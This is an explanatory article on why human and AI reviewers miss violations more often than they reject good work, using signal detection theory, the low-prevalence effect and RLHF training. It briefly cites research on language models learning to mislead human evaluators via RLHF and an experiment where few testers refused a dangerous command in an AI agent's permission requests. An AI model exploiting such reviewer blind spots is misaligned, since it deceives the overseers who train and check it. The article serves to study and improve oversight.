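# Asymmetry between confirming correct behavior and detecting violations in human review

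## The two ways a review can go wrong

A reviewer examines a piece of work and decides whether to approve it. Programmers review each other's code, auditors review company accounts, and people review the answers of AI systems. A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. One is to approve work that contains a violation, which is a fault the reviewer is supposed to catch, such as a bug, a false claim or a broken rule. The other is to reject work that is fine.

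A reviewer who almost never rejects good work may still approve a large share of bad work. Psychologists, software engineers and AI researchers have studied whether reviewers tend to behave this way, and why. The question matters more now that companies train AI systems on reviewers' verdicts, because the systems can learn the reviewers' mistakes.

### One reviewer, 1,000 outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them contain a violation. The share of outputs with a violation, here 10%, is the base rate. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and approves 95% of the correct outputs and 60% of the violating ones.

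| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Violating outputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The reviewer reaches the right verdict on 855 + 40 = 895 outputs, an accuracy of 89.5%, but rejects only 40% of the violating outputs (the catch rate). Of the 915 approved outputs, 855 (93.4%) are sound.

An accuracy of nearly 90% doesn't show that the reviewer did competent work, because someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading any would score 90%, half a point higher. Accuracy counts every item equally, and correct items outnumber violating ones nine to one, so it mostly measures how the reviewer treats correct work. The 93.4% also overstates the reviewer's skill, since 90% of the outputs were correct before review.

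An example from industrial inspection has the same base rate and a much better inspector. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, describes 100 electrical resistors from a production line, 10 of them outside their permitted range. A check with an ohmmeter accepts 83 of the 90 good resistors and rejects 9 of the 10 bad ones. It is right about 92 of the 100 resistors, only 2.5 percentage points better than the reviewer in the table, although its catch rate is 90% instead of 40%. The factory achieves this catch rate partly by accepting only resistors that measure a little inside the permitted range. This also makes it reject more good resistors, and 7 of the 16 it rejects are within the range.

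Real judges can perform much like the reviewer in the table. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges confirmed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, again slightly worse than approving everything.

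Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, tested language models as judges of whether chatbot answers respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With a brief prompt, the Qatari model Fanar agreed with human experts on 86% of the answers it judged. It flagged just 128 of 406 violating answers, about 32%, and wrongly flagged 19 of 1,772 compliant ones, about 1%. (Fanar's safety filter blocked roughly a third of the requests, violating answers especially, so the figures cover only what got past it.)

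### What to call the mistakes

"False positive" has two opposite meanings. OIML uses it for a bad item that passes inspection. Similarly, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a language model's wrong answer that a person accepts as right. Raad and colleagues instead treat finding a violation as the positive result, so a false positive is a compliant answer that a judge wrongly flags, and a false negative is a violation that the judge misses. Both usages are correct, because a positive is whatever a test is meant to find, whether that is soundness or a fault. A reader who compares false positive rates from two papers may therefore be comparing opposite mistakes.

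The PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, distinguishes the risk of "incorrect acceptance" from the risk of "incorrect rejection". From here on, a *false acceptance* is the approval of work that contains a violation, and a *false rejection* is the rejection of correct work, whatever terms the original study used. In studies of visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag, a false acceptance is called a miss and a false rejection is called a false alarm.

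An error rate also needs a stated denominator. The reviewer in the table makes 60 false acceptances, which are 60% of the violating outputs, 6.6% of the approved outputs and 6% of all outputs. OIML's "global consumer's risk" is a share of all items, so the resistor factory has a risk of 1% even though it passes one bad resistor in ten. From here on, the false acceptance rate is the share of *violating* items that the reviewer approves, or one minus the catch rate.

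### Three reasons to miss a violation

A catch rate of 40% leaves open why the reviewer missed the other 60 violations. People easily confuse three explanations.

Violations may be hard to perceive. An invented court citation can look just like a genuine one to a reviewer who sees only the page. Psychologists call the ability to tell violating items from correct ones *discrimination*.

A reviewer may also notice something odd and approve anyway because their *criterion*, the amount of evidence they need to reject something, is high. Raad and colleagues came close to isolating this kind of bias with 711 answers that human experts had placed between compliant and violating. Neither verdict is correct for these answers, so a judge's choices show which way it tends to go when in doubt. Given identical instructions, an OpenAI model classified 62% of them as violations, and Fanar about 9%.

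A reviewer can also run checks that are unlikely to expose the fault. Wen and colleagues found this among student programmers judging whether AI-written programs were correct. The students could write unit tests, which run a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. They wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept to simple inputs, without large numbers or complicated strings. The benchmark the problems came from has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program that breaks only on large numbers will pass all the students' tests, no matter how alert the students are or how strictly they would treat a failed test.

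Telling reviewers to be stricter will produce more rejections. If the reviewers were too inclined to approve, many of the extra rejections will be deserved. If they cannot tell good work from bad, they will reject more correct items in about the same proportion as violating ones. And if a faulty program passes every test the reviewer thinks of running, being stricter will not help the reviewer catch the fault, because none of the results look doubtful.

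### Why an approval rate proves so little

Companies often have a simpler number to hand, the share of items that reviewers approve. By itself it supports none of the three explanations. It does not even establish that reviewers miss anything, because it mixes the quality of the work with the reviewers' treatment of both kinds of item:

approval rate = (share correct × approval rate of correct items) + (share violating × approval rate of violating items)

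The reviewer in the table has an approval rate of 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.915. Jain and colleagues use the same equation to estimate the true quality of work from the approval rates of AI judges, but they need some items that humans have already labeled. Without such labels, there are three unknowns and only one measurement. A flawless reviewer would approve 915 of 1,000 outputs if 85 were violations. A reviewer who caught 85 of 100 violations and made no false rejections would also approve 915. Someone who ignored the outputs and approved 91.5% of them at random would approve 915 on average, but would catch only eight or nine of every 100 violations.

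The approval rate also changes less than quality does. The reviewer in the table would approve 95% of 1,000 outputs if none contained violations, and 77.5% if half did. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out the extreme case, in which a judge that approves everything produces a score of 100% whatever the true quality.

An approval rate can't show how well reviewers detect violations unless the number of violations is known. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, which the company interprets as a sign of reflexive clicking. That may well be right. But Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, and if 97% of them were safe, perfect reviewers would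 also approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are evidently able to refuse, but that figure is no easier to interpret without a count of the bad plans.

Anthropic's experiment is much more informative than either percentage. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The experimenters could measure this catch rate because they knew where the violation was. The result calls for caution because Anthropic was making a case for replacing human approval with an automated check, and because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. People may be more careful on their own machines. The experiment also doesn't settle which of the three explanations is right, although the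 command was so plainly dangerous that many testers seem not to have read it.

### How verdicts become training

AI developers use human verdicts to train models as well as to check quality. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes data on people's preferences as the proxy developers use instead. The technique it is named after, RLHF, has three steps.

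1. An AI system writes outputs, and people judge them.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from those judgments to predict what people would think of a new output, and expresses the prediction as a score.
3. The AI system writes many more outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

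The third step needs far more verdicts than people could supply at a reasonable cost, so a reward model supplies them. It learns to predict people's judgments of outputs, which may be wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a human reviewer short of time considers it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, and developers hope that correctness rises with it. The score can also reflect many other influences, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from Lambert's course on the subject, lists the annotator's psychology and culture, and even the interface the annotator used.

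If the 1,000 verdicts in the table were used to train a system, 60 violating outputs would be labeled good and 45 correct outputs would be labeled bad, with nothing to mark those labels as mistakes. How much harm they did would depend on whether the mistakes followed a pattern the system could learn.

Some developers train without a reward model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training a code-completion tool directly on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training therefore favors showing any suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. A suggestion's correctness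 affects the reward only to the extent that programmers notice it when deciding whether to accept.

Accepting or rejecting a suggestion is a verdict on a single item. So is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a ChatGPT answer, which became an additional reward signal in an update of April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Much RLHF data has a different form: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard statistical model for such choices, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, ties the choice to the difference between two scores:

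probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being chosen. Scores of 3 and 2 therefore predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, explains that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Comparisons therefore do not show where on the scale acceptable work begins.

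For ranking answers, label format may matter less than one would expect. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares a reward model trained on separate good-or-bad labels with one trained on pairs. The model trained on pairs ranked answers better, but the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples.

The effect of a reviewer's mistakes depends a good deal on the review format. A reviewer comparing two answers that both contain violations still has to pick one, and that answer gets the credit even if the reviewer would have rejected it on its own. A general lean toward approval should largely cancel out of the choice because it favors both answers alike, but a failure to notice the violation in one of them does not cancel out.

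## Telling poor discrimination from a lean toward approval

A low catch rate can come from poor discrimination or from a high criterion, and signal detection theory provides a separate measure for each.

The theory treats a judgment as a noisy measurement. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces this idea to Gustav Fechner in the 19th century. When people compare two similar weights, the lighter one sometimes feels heavier, and Fechner attributed such mistakes to random variation in the sensation. In the early 1950s, statisticians and perception researchers developed the idea into a theory of yes-or-no decisions. David Green and John Swets set it out in an influential 1966 textbook, and psychologists have since applied it to juries, medical diagnosis and factory inspection.

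### Two bell curves and a threshold

Suppose a single number, *x*, represents how suspicious an item seems to a reviewer who has examined it, with higher values meaning more evidence of a violation. Violating items have higher values on average, but some look harmless, and some correct items look odd. A graph of how often each value occurs therefore has two overlapping curves, one for correct items and one for violating items. In the standard version of the theory, both are bell curves (normal distributions) of the same width.

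That width is the standard deviation. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell violations from correct behavior.

The reviewer rejects every item whose *x* exceeds a threshold. The criterion, c, is the signed distance from the midpoint between the peaks to that threshold. The reviewer leans toward approval if c is positive, toward rejection if c is negative, and neither way if c is 0.

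If the midpoint is at zero, the peaks are at −d′/2 and +d′/2. The catch rate is the part of the violating curve above the threshold, and the false rejection rate is the part of the correct curve above it:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false rejection rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

A reviewer with d′ = 2 and a threshold at c = 0 catches Φ(1), or about 84%, of violations and falsely rejects Φ(−1), or about 16%, of correct items. If the reviewer moves the threshold to c = 0.8, the catch rate drops to Φ(0.2), about 58%, and the false rejection rate to Φ(−1.8), about 4%. The reviewer still distinguishes violations from correct items equally well, because d′ is still 2. But someone who looked only at the catch rate would think the reviewer had become less skilled, and someone who looked only at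 false rejections would think the reviewer had improved.

Averaging the two kinds of correct decision doesn't separate poor discrimination from a lean toward approval. Wixted compares two people taking a memory test in which half the faces are old and half are new. One recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognize 16% of the new ones. The other's rates are 98% and 50%. They score 84% and 74% correct, yet both discriminate about equally well (d′ of about 2) and differ only in how readily they say "old". *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to grading AI reviewers by accuracy alone.

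### Working back from the verdicts

An experimenter usually knows the two rates and wants to find d′ and c. Let z be the inverse of Φ, which converts a percentage back into a position on the bell curve. Then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The reviewer of 1,000 outputs who caught 40% of the violations and falsely rejected 5% of the correct outputs has a d′ of 1.39 and a c of 0.95. These values indicate moderate discrimination and a marked lean toward approval. If the model is right, moving the threshold to the midpoint would raise the number of violations caught from 40 to about 76 out of 100, but it would also raise false rejections from 45 to about 219.

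The Qatari model Fanar has a catch rate of 32% and a false rejection rate of about 1%, which give a d′ of 1.82 and a c of 1.39. It catches a smaller share of violations than the imaginary reviewer but discriminates better, because it so rarely flags a compliant answer.

The distinction matters when someone wants to improve a review process, because training reviewers to see better addresses poor discrimination, not a lean toward approval. In 1949 a radiologist pointed out that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) attributes this partly to radiologists using different thresholds. The profession responded by telling radiologists to go through all the images with a low threshold for suspicion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

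The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This is a problem with reviewers who almost never reject good work. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, which has the same title as Wixted's article, describes a common fix, which is to add half an item to each of the four cells of the results table. A reviewer who rejects none of 20 correct items then has a false rejection rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. Rejecting none of 200 gives a rate of 0.25%, and this difference alone raises d′ by about 0.8. Estimating d′ for very lenient reviewers therefore requires many correct items as well as many violations.

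### The cheapest place for the threshold

The midpoint threshold, c = 0, is the best choice only in special cases, such as when violations are as common as correct items and the two mistakes are equally harmful. A different threshold is therefore not necessarily a bias to correct.

To find the best threshold in general, let p be the base rate and suppose that correct verdicts carry no penalty. The *likelihood ratio* for an item with evidence *x* is the height of the violating curve at *x* divided by the height of the correct curve there, which equals e^(d′*x*) for these two bell curves. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item contains a violation are the odds before the review, p/(1 − p), multiplied by this ratio.

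Approving the item risks the cost of a false acceptance, and rejecting it risks the cost of a false rejection. Rejection has the lower expected cost when

p × e^(d′*x*) × cost of false acceptance > (1 − p) × cost of false rejection

Solving for *x* gives the threshold that minimizes the total cost:

c* = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of false rejection / cost of false acceptance)]

Landy derives a more general version that also assigns values to correct verdicts. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the base rate and the penalties for errors shift the threshold separately, and their effects can cancel out.

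Suppose 5% of items contain violations and the reviewer has a d′ of 2. The table shows the best threshold for different costs.

| Cost of a false acceptance, relative to a false rejection | Best threshold (c*) | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 5 times as high | 0.67 | 63% | 5% |
| 19 times as high | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 100 times as high | −0.83 | 97% | 43% |

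When false acceptances and false rejections are equally bad, the ideal reviewer misses about 68% of violations. Out of 1,000 items, this reviewer makes about 34 false acceptances and 6 false rejections, for a total of 40 mistakes. A reviewer with the same discrimination and a threshold at the midpoint would miss only 8 violations but falsely reject 151 correct items, for a total of 159 mistakes, nearly four times as many.

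The imaginary reviewer of 1,000 outputs is too strict by this standard. With a base rate of 10%, a d′ of 1.39 and equal costs, the best threshold is about 1.58, at which the reviewer would catch only 19% of violations. This strictness explains how a reviewer with real ability could be less accurate than someone who approved everything unread.

Discrimination also affects the best threshold. Because d′ is in the denominator, a reviewer who discriminates poorly should lean further in whichever direction the base rate and the relative harm of each error favor. If 5% of items are violations and both kinds of error are equally harmful, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 3 catches 70% of violations, while one with a d′ of 1 catches fewer than 1%. The weaker reviewer's evidence almost never outweighs the 19-to-1 odds that an item is fine.

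In *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, Lynn and Barrett (2014) studied people who earned points for judging whether faces were angry. Among 75 participants who saw relatively few angry faces, those with poorer discrimination (lower d′) tended to require more evidence before calling a face angry (higher c), with a correlation of −0.48 between the two measures. Participants whose thresholds were closer to the optimum for their own ability earned more points. A reviewer with a low d′ and a high c may therefore have only one weakness, poor discrimination, and a threshold sensibly adjusted to it.

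### Whose costs?

A lean toward approval can be the best response to rare violations and imperfect evidence. Whether it is the best response in a particular case depends on how bad a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection. Every threshold is ideal for some ratio of the two, so a threshold can't be judged from the verdicts alone. The imaginary reviewer's threshold would be ideal if a false acceptance were about 2.4 times as bad as a false rejection, and the 1,000 verdicts contain no evidence about whether it is.

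In some kinds of review, one type of error is clearly worse than the other. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where a false alarm leads to a closer search and an annoyed passenger, but a miss could let a bomb onto a plane. The base rate favors approval because bombs are extremely rare, but the possible harm from a miss is a reason to lean toward suspicion.

Lynn and Barrett cite evidence that people adapt their thresholds to base rates more easily than to payoffs. If so, reviewers who learn from experience that violations are rare, but give too little weight to the harm a violation does, will approve too often. They may still come close to maximizing the number of correct verdicts. In one of Lynn and Barrett's simulations, the most accurate threshold gets 84% of decisions right and yields an average of 7.1 points, while a threshold with 82% accuracy yields 7.5.

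The consequences for the reviewer can also differ from the consequences for everyone else. Rejecting a colleague's work may mean writing an explanation, having an argument and reviewing the work again next week. A false acceptance often harms users, perhaps months later, and people may never trace the harm back to the reviewer.

Suppose that both mistakes are equally bad for the reviewer, but that a false acceptance is 19 times as bad for the organization as a false rejection. With a base rate of 5% and a d′ of 2, the reviewer's best threshold is 1.47 and the organization's is 0. The organization's losses per 1,000 items are equivalent to about 650 false rejections at the reviewer's threshold and about 300 at its own. The reviewer's choice is rational, but it more than doubles the organization's losses. Better training in recognizing violations would reduce the losses, but to remove the conflict,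 the organization would have to change the consequences of each mistake for the reviewer.

### When violations vary in difficulty

All these calculations assume two bell curves of equal width. Approve-or-reject verdicts can't test that assumption because they supply only two rates. The model has two adjustable numbers, so it fits any pair of rates perfectly, except when a rate is 0% or 100%.

Testing the model requires results at several thresholds, which an experimenter can get by changing the instructions or payoffs between rounds or by asking for confidence ratings. If reviewers rate each item from 1 (certainly fine) to 5 (certainly a violation), the experimenter can count only the 5s as rejections, then the 4s and 5s, and so on, which gives four thresholds from one set of ratings. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) uses a confidence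 scale to obtain six thresholds for people checking face matches.

Plotting the catch rate against the false rejection rate at each threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve. Changing the threshold moves a reviewer along the curve, while better discrimination moves the whole curve toward the corner where the reviewer catches every violation and falsely rejects nothing. The area under the curve equals the chance that the reviewer could pick out the violation when shown one violating item and one correct item. With a d′ of 2, the chance is 92%. A lean toward approval cancels out here too, though Landy notes that people often favor one position in a pair over the other.

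Measured curves often depart from the equal-width model. Under that model, converting both rates to z-values should turn the ROC curve into a straight line with a slope of 1. Swets reported in 1986 that the observed lines are straight but their slopes vary, which suggests that one bell curve is often wider than the other. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) describe the same irregularity in memory research in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*. Studied items probably vary more in how familiar they feel than unstudied ones, because people learn some of them better than others.

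Violations in reviewed work are likely to vary in a similar way, since some bugs crash a program at once and others are nearly invisible. In an extreme case, half of all violations might be glaring, with a d′ of 4, and the other half might look exactly like correct work, with a d′ of 0. A reviewer who falsely rejects 2.3% of correct items would then catch 50% of violations, and the standard formula would give an overall d′ of 2. The equal-width model predicts that this reviewer could catch 84% of violations by accepting a false rejection rate of 16%. The reviewer would actually catch only 58%, because they were already catching nearly all the glaring violations and can catch more of the invisible ones only by rejecting more items at random. At the new threshold, the formula gives a d′ of 1.2, although the reviewer's evidence is unchanged.

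Mistakes of this kind can reverse a comparison between two people. Brady and colleagues imagine a memory test with 1,000 old and 1,000 new pictures. Tim recognizes 900 of the old pictures and wrongly claims to recognize 500 of the new ones, while John recognizes 800 old pictures and wrongly claims to recognize 150 new ones. John's d′ is 1.88 and Tim's is 1.28, so by this measure John has the better memory. But in their example, Tim would beat John on both counts if he used a stricter threshold, recognizing 850 old pictures and wrongly claiming to recognize only 100 new ones. The numbers are invented, but Brady and colleagues modeled them on real memory data. They recommend that researchers collect full ROC curves or have people choose between two items.

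If the distribution of *x* is wider for violating items than for correct ones, both extremely high and extremely low values are more likely to come from violating items. The ideal reviewer then needs two cut-offs, rejecting work that looks suspiciously clean as well as work that looks bad.

### All-or-nothing detection

Rival theories do not use graded evidence. In the simplest *threshold model*, a reviewer either spots a violation or has no evidence of it. When reviewers spot nothing, they approve most items and reject a few by guesswork.

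This model can also reproduce the imaginary reviewer's rates. If the reviewer spots 37% of violations and rejects 5% of everything else at random, the catch rate is 40% and the false rejection rate is 5%. The two models predict different results if the reviewer becomes stricter. If the reviewer starts rejecting 24% of correct items, the catch rate should rise to about 76% under the standard graded-evidence model, but only to about 52% under the threshold model, because the extra rejections are guesses. An organization therefore needs to know which model is more accurate to predict whether stricter instructions will help.

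The shape of the ROC curve can help decide between the two models, since this threshold model predicts a straight line on ordinary axes and signal detection theory predicts a curved one. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* describes curved results as typical of visual experiments and straight ones as very rare. Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, tested five properties of signal detection models, including the absence of an all-or-nothing threshold, and found strong support for the theory. However, *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* cites mixed results, with signs of graded evidence when people rank words and faces by how likely they are to have seen them before, and signs of all-or-nothing states in some related tests that ask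 for confidence judgments.

All this evidence comes from perception and memory, and it may not carry over to code or long documents. A programmer who hasn't noticed that a loop runs one time too many may feel no unease to act on. But a reviewer can find a citation or a piece of reasoning more or less doubtful. The effect of stricter instructions probably depends on the type of violation, so it would be unwise to predict it from a single pair of rates.

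### Reviewers who stop looking

Signal detection theory takes a reviewer's evidence as given, but real reviewers also decide how much evidence to collect. If evidence arrives in independent pieces of equal value, d′ grows with the square root of their number. A reviewer who would have a d′ of 2 after examining everything has a d′ of 1 after examining a quarter of it. With the threshold at the midpoint, the catch rate falls from 84% to 69%, and false rejections rise from 16% to 31%.

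In other models of decision-making, a person gathers evidence until the running total reaches an upper or lower boundary. A reviewer who needs little evidence to approve will stop early on items that look fine at first, including those whose violations appear later. The lean toward approval then reduces the evidence the reviewer collects, so d′ and c no longer measure discrimination and the lean toward approval separately.

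An even simpler kind of inattention can distort both measures. Suppose a reviewer approves every second item without reading it, but judges the rest well and with no lean, with a d′ of 2 and a threshold at the midpoint. Across all items, the reviewer catches 42% of violations and falsely rejects 8% of correct items. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.21 and a c of 0.80, which misleadingly suggest mediocre discrimination and a lean toward approval. Training the reviewer to spot violations, or telling them to be tougher on doubtful cases, would not help with the items they don't read.

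The choice of checks causes a similar problem. The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' study ran only a few simple tests. A program that fails only on large numbers gives the same results on those tests as a correct program, so if the students rely on the tests, their d′ for that fault is zero, however capable they are. A measured d′ therefore reflects both the reviewers' ability and the checks they ran. To find out how much of a low d′ comes from the checks, an experimenter could give every reviewer the same complete set of test results and see how much the catch rate rises at the same false rejection rate.

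## When violations are rare

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on how often violations occur. When people search images for something, they miss a larger share of it when it is rare than when it is common. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. Reviewers' catch rate on a test set that is half violations may therefore be much higher than their catch rate in ordinary work, where violations are rare.

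Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which radiologists read a set of 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also added the same 100 cases to a hospital's normal workload over many months. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the normal workload, more than double their miss rate on the set. Screening programs are thought to miss 20–30% of cancers, and Wolfe suggests that rarity might cause perhaps half of those misses.

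Many violations are rarer still. In an airport-security game, players watched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Because detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared, a reviewer who finds some violation every day could still be bad at noticing a kind that comes up once a year.

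### Two thresholds

Someone searching an image has to judge each object they examine and decide when to stop looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that the rarity of targets affects both the criterion applied to each object and the *quitting threshold*, which determines how long the person searches before declaring the image clear. In their experiments, the criterion and the time people took to say "absent" changed with the base rate of targets, while discrimination and the time people took to report a target did not.

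Eye tracking can separate the two kinds of miss. A person whose gaze never lands on the target stopped too early or looked in the wrong places, while one who looks straight at it and still says "absent" needed more evidence or failed to recognize it. In one experiment where 10% of images contained a target, people never looked at the target in 76% of the misses, a figure cited in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024).

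But early quitting can't be the whole explanation. Becker and colleagues had some participants watch 24 letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes, with new letters constantly replacing old ones, and press a key whenever they saw the target. Participants never had to report that the target was absent, so they had no search to end early. Yet rarity reduced detection about as much as it did with still images. The researchers suggest that rarity may instead raise the level of activation an object needs before it attracts attention.

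### Sixty-two comparisons

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest synthesis of this research. The meta-analysis pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches at a medium base rate (40–60%) with searches at a low one (1–30%, mostly 2–5%).

They measured each change as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. The criterion was much higher when targets were rare, with a *g* of −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The value is negative because they subtracted the low-prevalence score from the medium-prevalence one. They expect 95% of future studies to find a value between −3.50 and −0.10, so the shift varies widely in size but is nearly always in the same direction. Discrimination showed no reliable change, with a *g* of 0.13 (confidence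 interval −0.11 to 0.37).

The shift was larger when the base rate fell further, and also when people learned after every image whether they had been right. This feedback added about 0.97 to the shift, although the confidence interval was wide, from 0.08 to 1.86. Summary feedback at the end of a block of images made no detectable difference, but all six estimates for it came from a single publication. The experts, who were radiologists and airport security officers, did not shift reliably less than novices.

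The average shift of −1.80 is probably somewhat exaggerated. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when researchers don't publish weak results. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are the more likely cause. They may be right, but they included only published studies, and they could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects because the original papers reported too little data. Still, reversing the sign of the average would take a great many missing studies.

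The finding about discrimination is also less certain than it seems. If people search less of each image, they collect less evidence, so d′ should fall. One possible reason it doesn't is that when someone makes no false alarms, Caruso and colleagues replace the zero with half an error, which produces a higher d′ when there are more target-free images. Experiments with rare targets usually have more of these images, so the correction could hide a real loss of discrimination in easy searches, where false alarms are very rare.

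### Is the shift a mistake?

The best threshold rises as violations become rarer, so the low-prevalence effect may be rational. Hedges' *g* can't show whether people shift their threshold too far, because it measures the change relative to the variation between people, not in units of c. The miss rates from 2005 allow a rough check.

If the volunteers had no bias toward either answer when half the images contained a tool, their 7% miss rate implies a d′ of 2.95. If d′ stayed the same at a base rate of 1%, the 30% miss rate implies that their threshold, c, rose from 0 to 0.95. The best threshold at that base rate is 1.56 if misses and false alarms are equally bad. The table shows what each threshold would produce in 1,000 images, 10 of which contain a tool.

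| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift (c = 0) | 0.7 | 69 | 70 |
| Shift implied by the 30% miss rate (c = 0.95) | 3.0 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Fewest mistakes (c = 1.56) | 5.3 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

On these assumptions, the volunteers moved only about 60% of the way to the most accurate threshold. A perfectly calibrated searcher who cared only about the number of mistakes would have missed more than half the tools.

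If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the best threshold is lower at every base rate, but the ideal shift between two base rates stays the same. For example, if a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold is −1.56 when half the images contain a target and 0 when 1% do, still a shift of 1.56. A searcher at 0.95 would then have erred by starting from a neutral threshold instead of a low one. Their threshold is right only if a miss is about six times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would accept that ratio for a tumor or a bomb, and Wolfe doubts that fewer false alarms can easily make up for the extra misses in such work.

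This calculation attributes every extra miss to the criterion. If people also stop searching sooner, the comparison has to include the value of their time. Wolfe compares searchers to berry pickers, who do best by leaving a bush once it yields less than the average for the field. A radiologist who followed the same rule would stop searching one patient's scan because other patients' scans had more to find.

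### The opposite shift

In some experiments, people become more inclined to see a target when targets are rare. David Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that as blue dots became rare, people judging whether dots were blue or purple called more of the ambiguous ones blue. The same happened with threatening faces and, most relevant to reviewing, with research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people judged more of the borderline ones unethical. The researchers named this *prevalence-induced concept change*.

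Feedback explains much of the conflict. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer and 600 without. In both conditions the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots, and nobody told the participants. They became more reluctant to say "blue" with feedback and more willing without it, while their ability to tell the colors apart changed little in either condition. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had done the feedback condition first did not widen their category when feedback was removed. They seem to have kept the stricter standard they had just learned.

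Lyu and colleagues think people respond to whatever they can keep track of. When blue dots are rare, most mistakes are false alarms because there are so many purple dots to get wrong. Feedback makes this obvious, so people say "blue" less. Without feedback, they can notice only that they have been saying "blue" less often, so they may suspect that their standard has slipped and try to correct for it by saying "blue" more.

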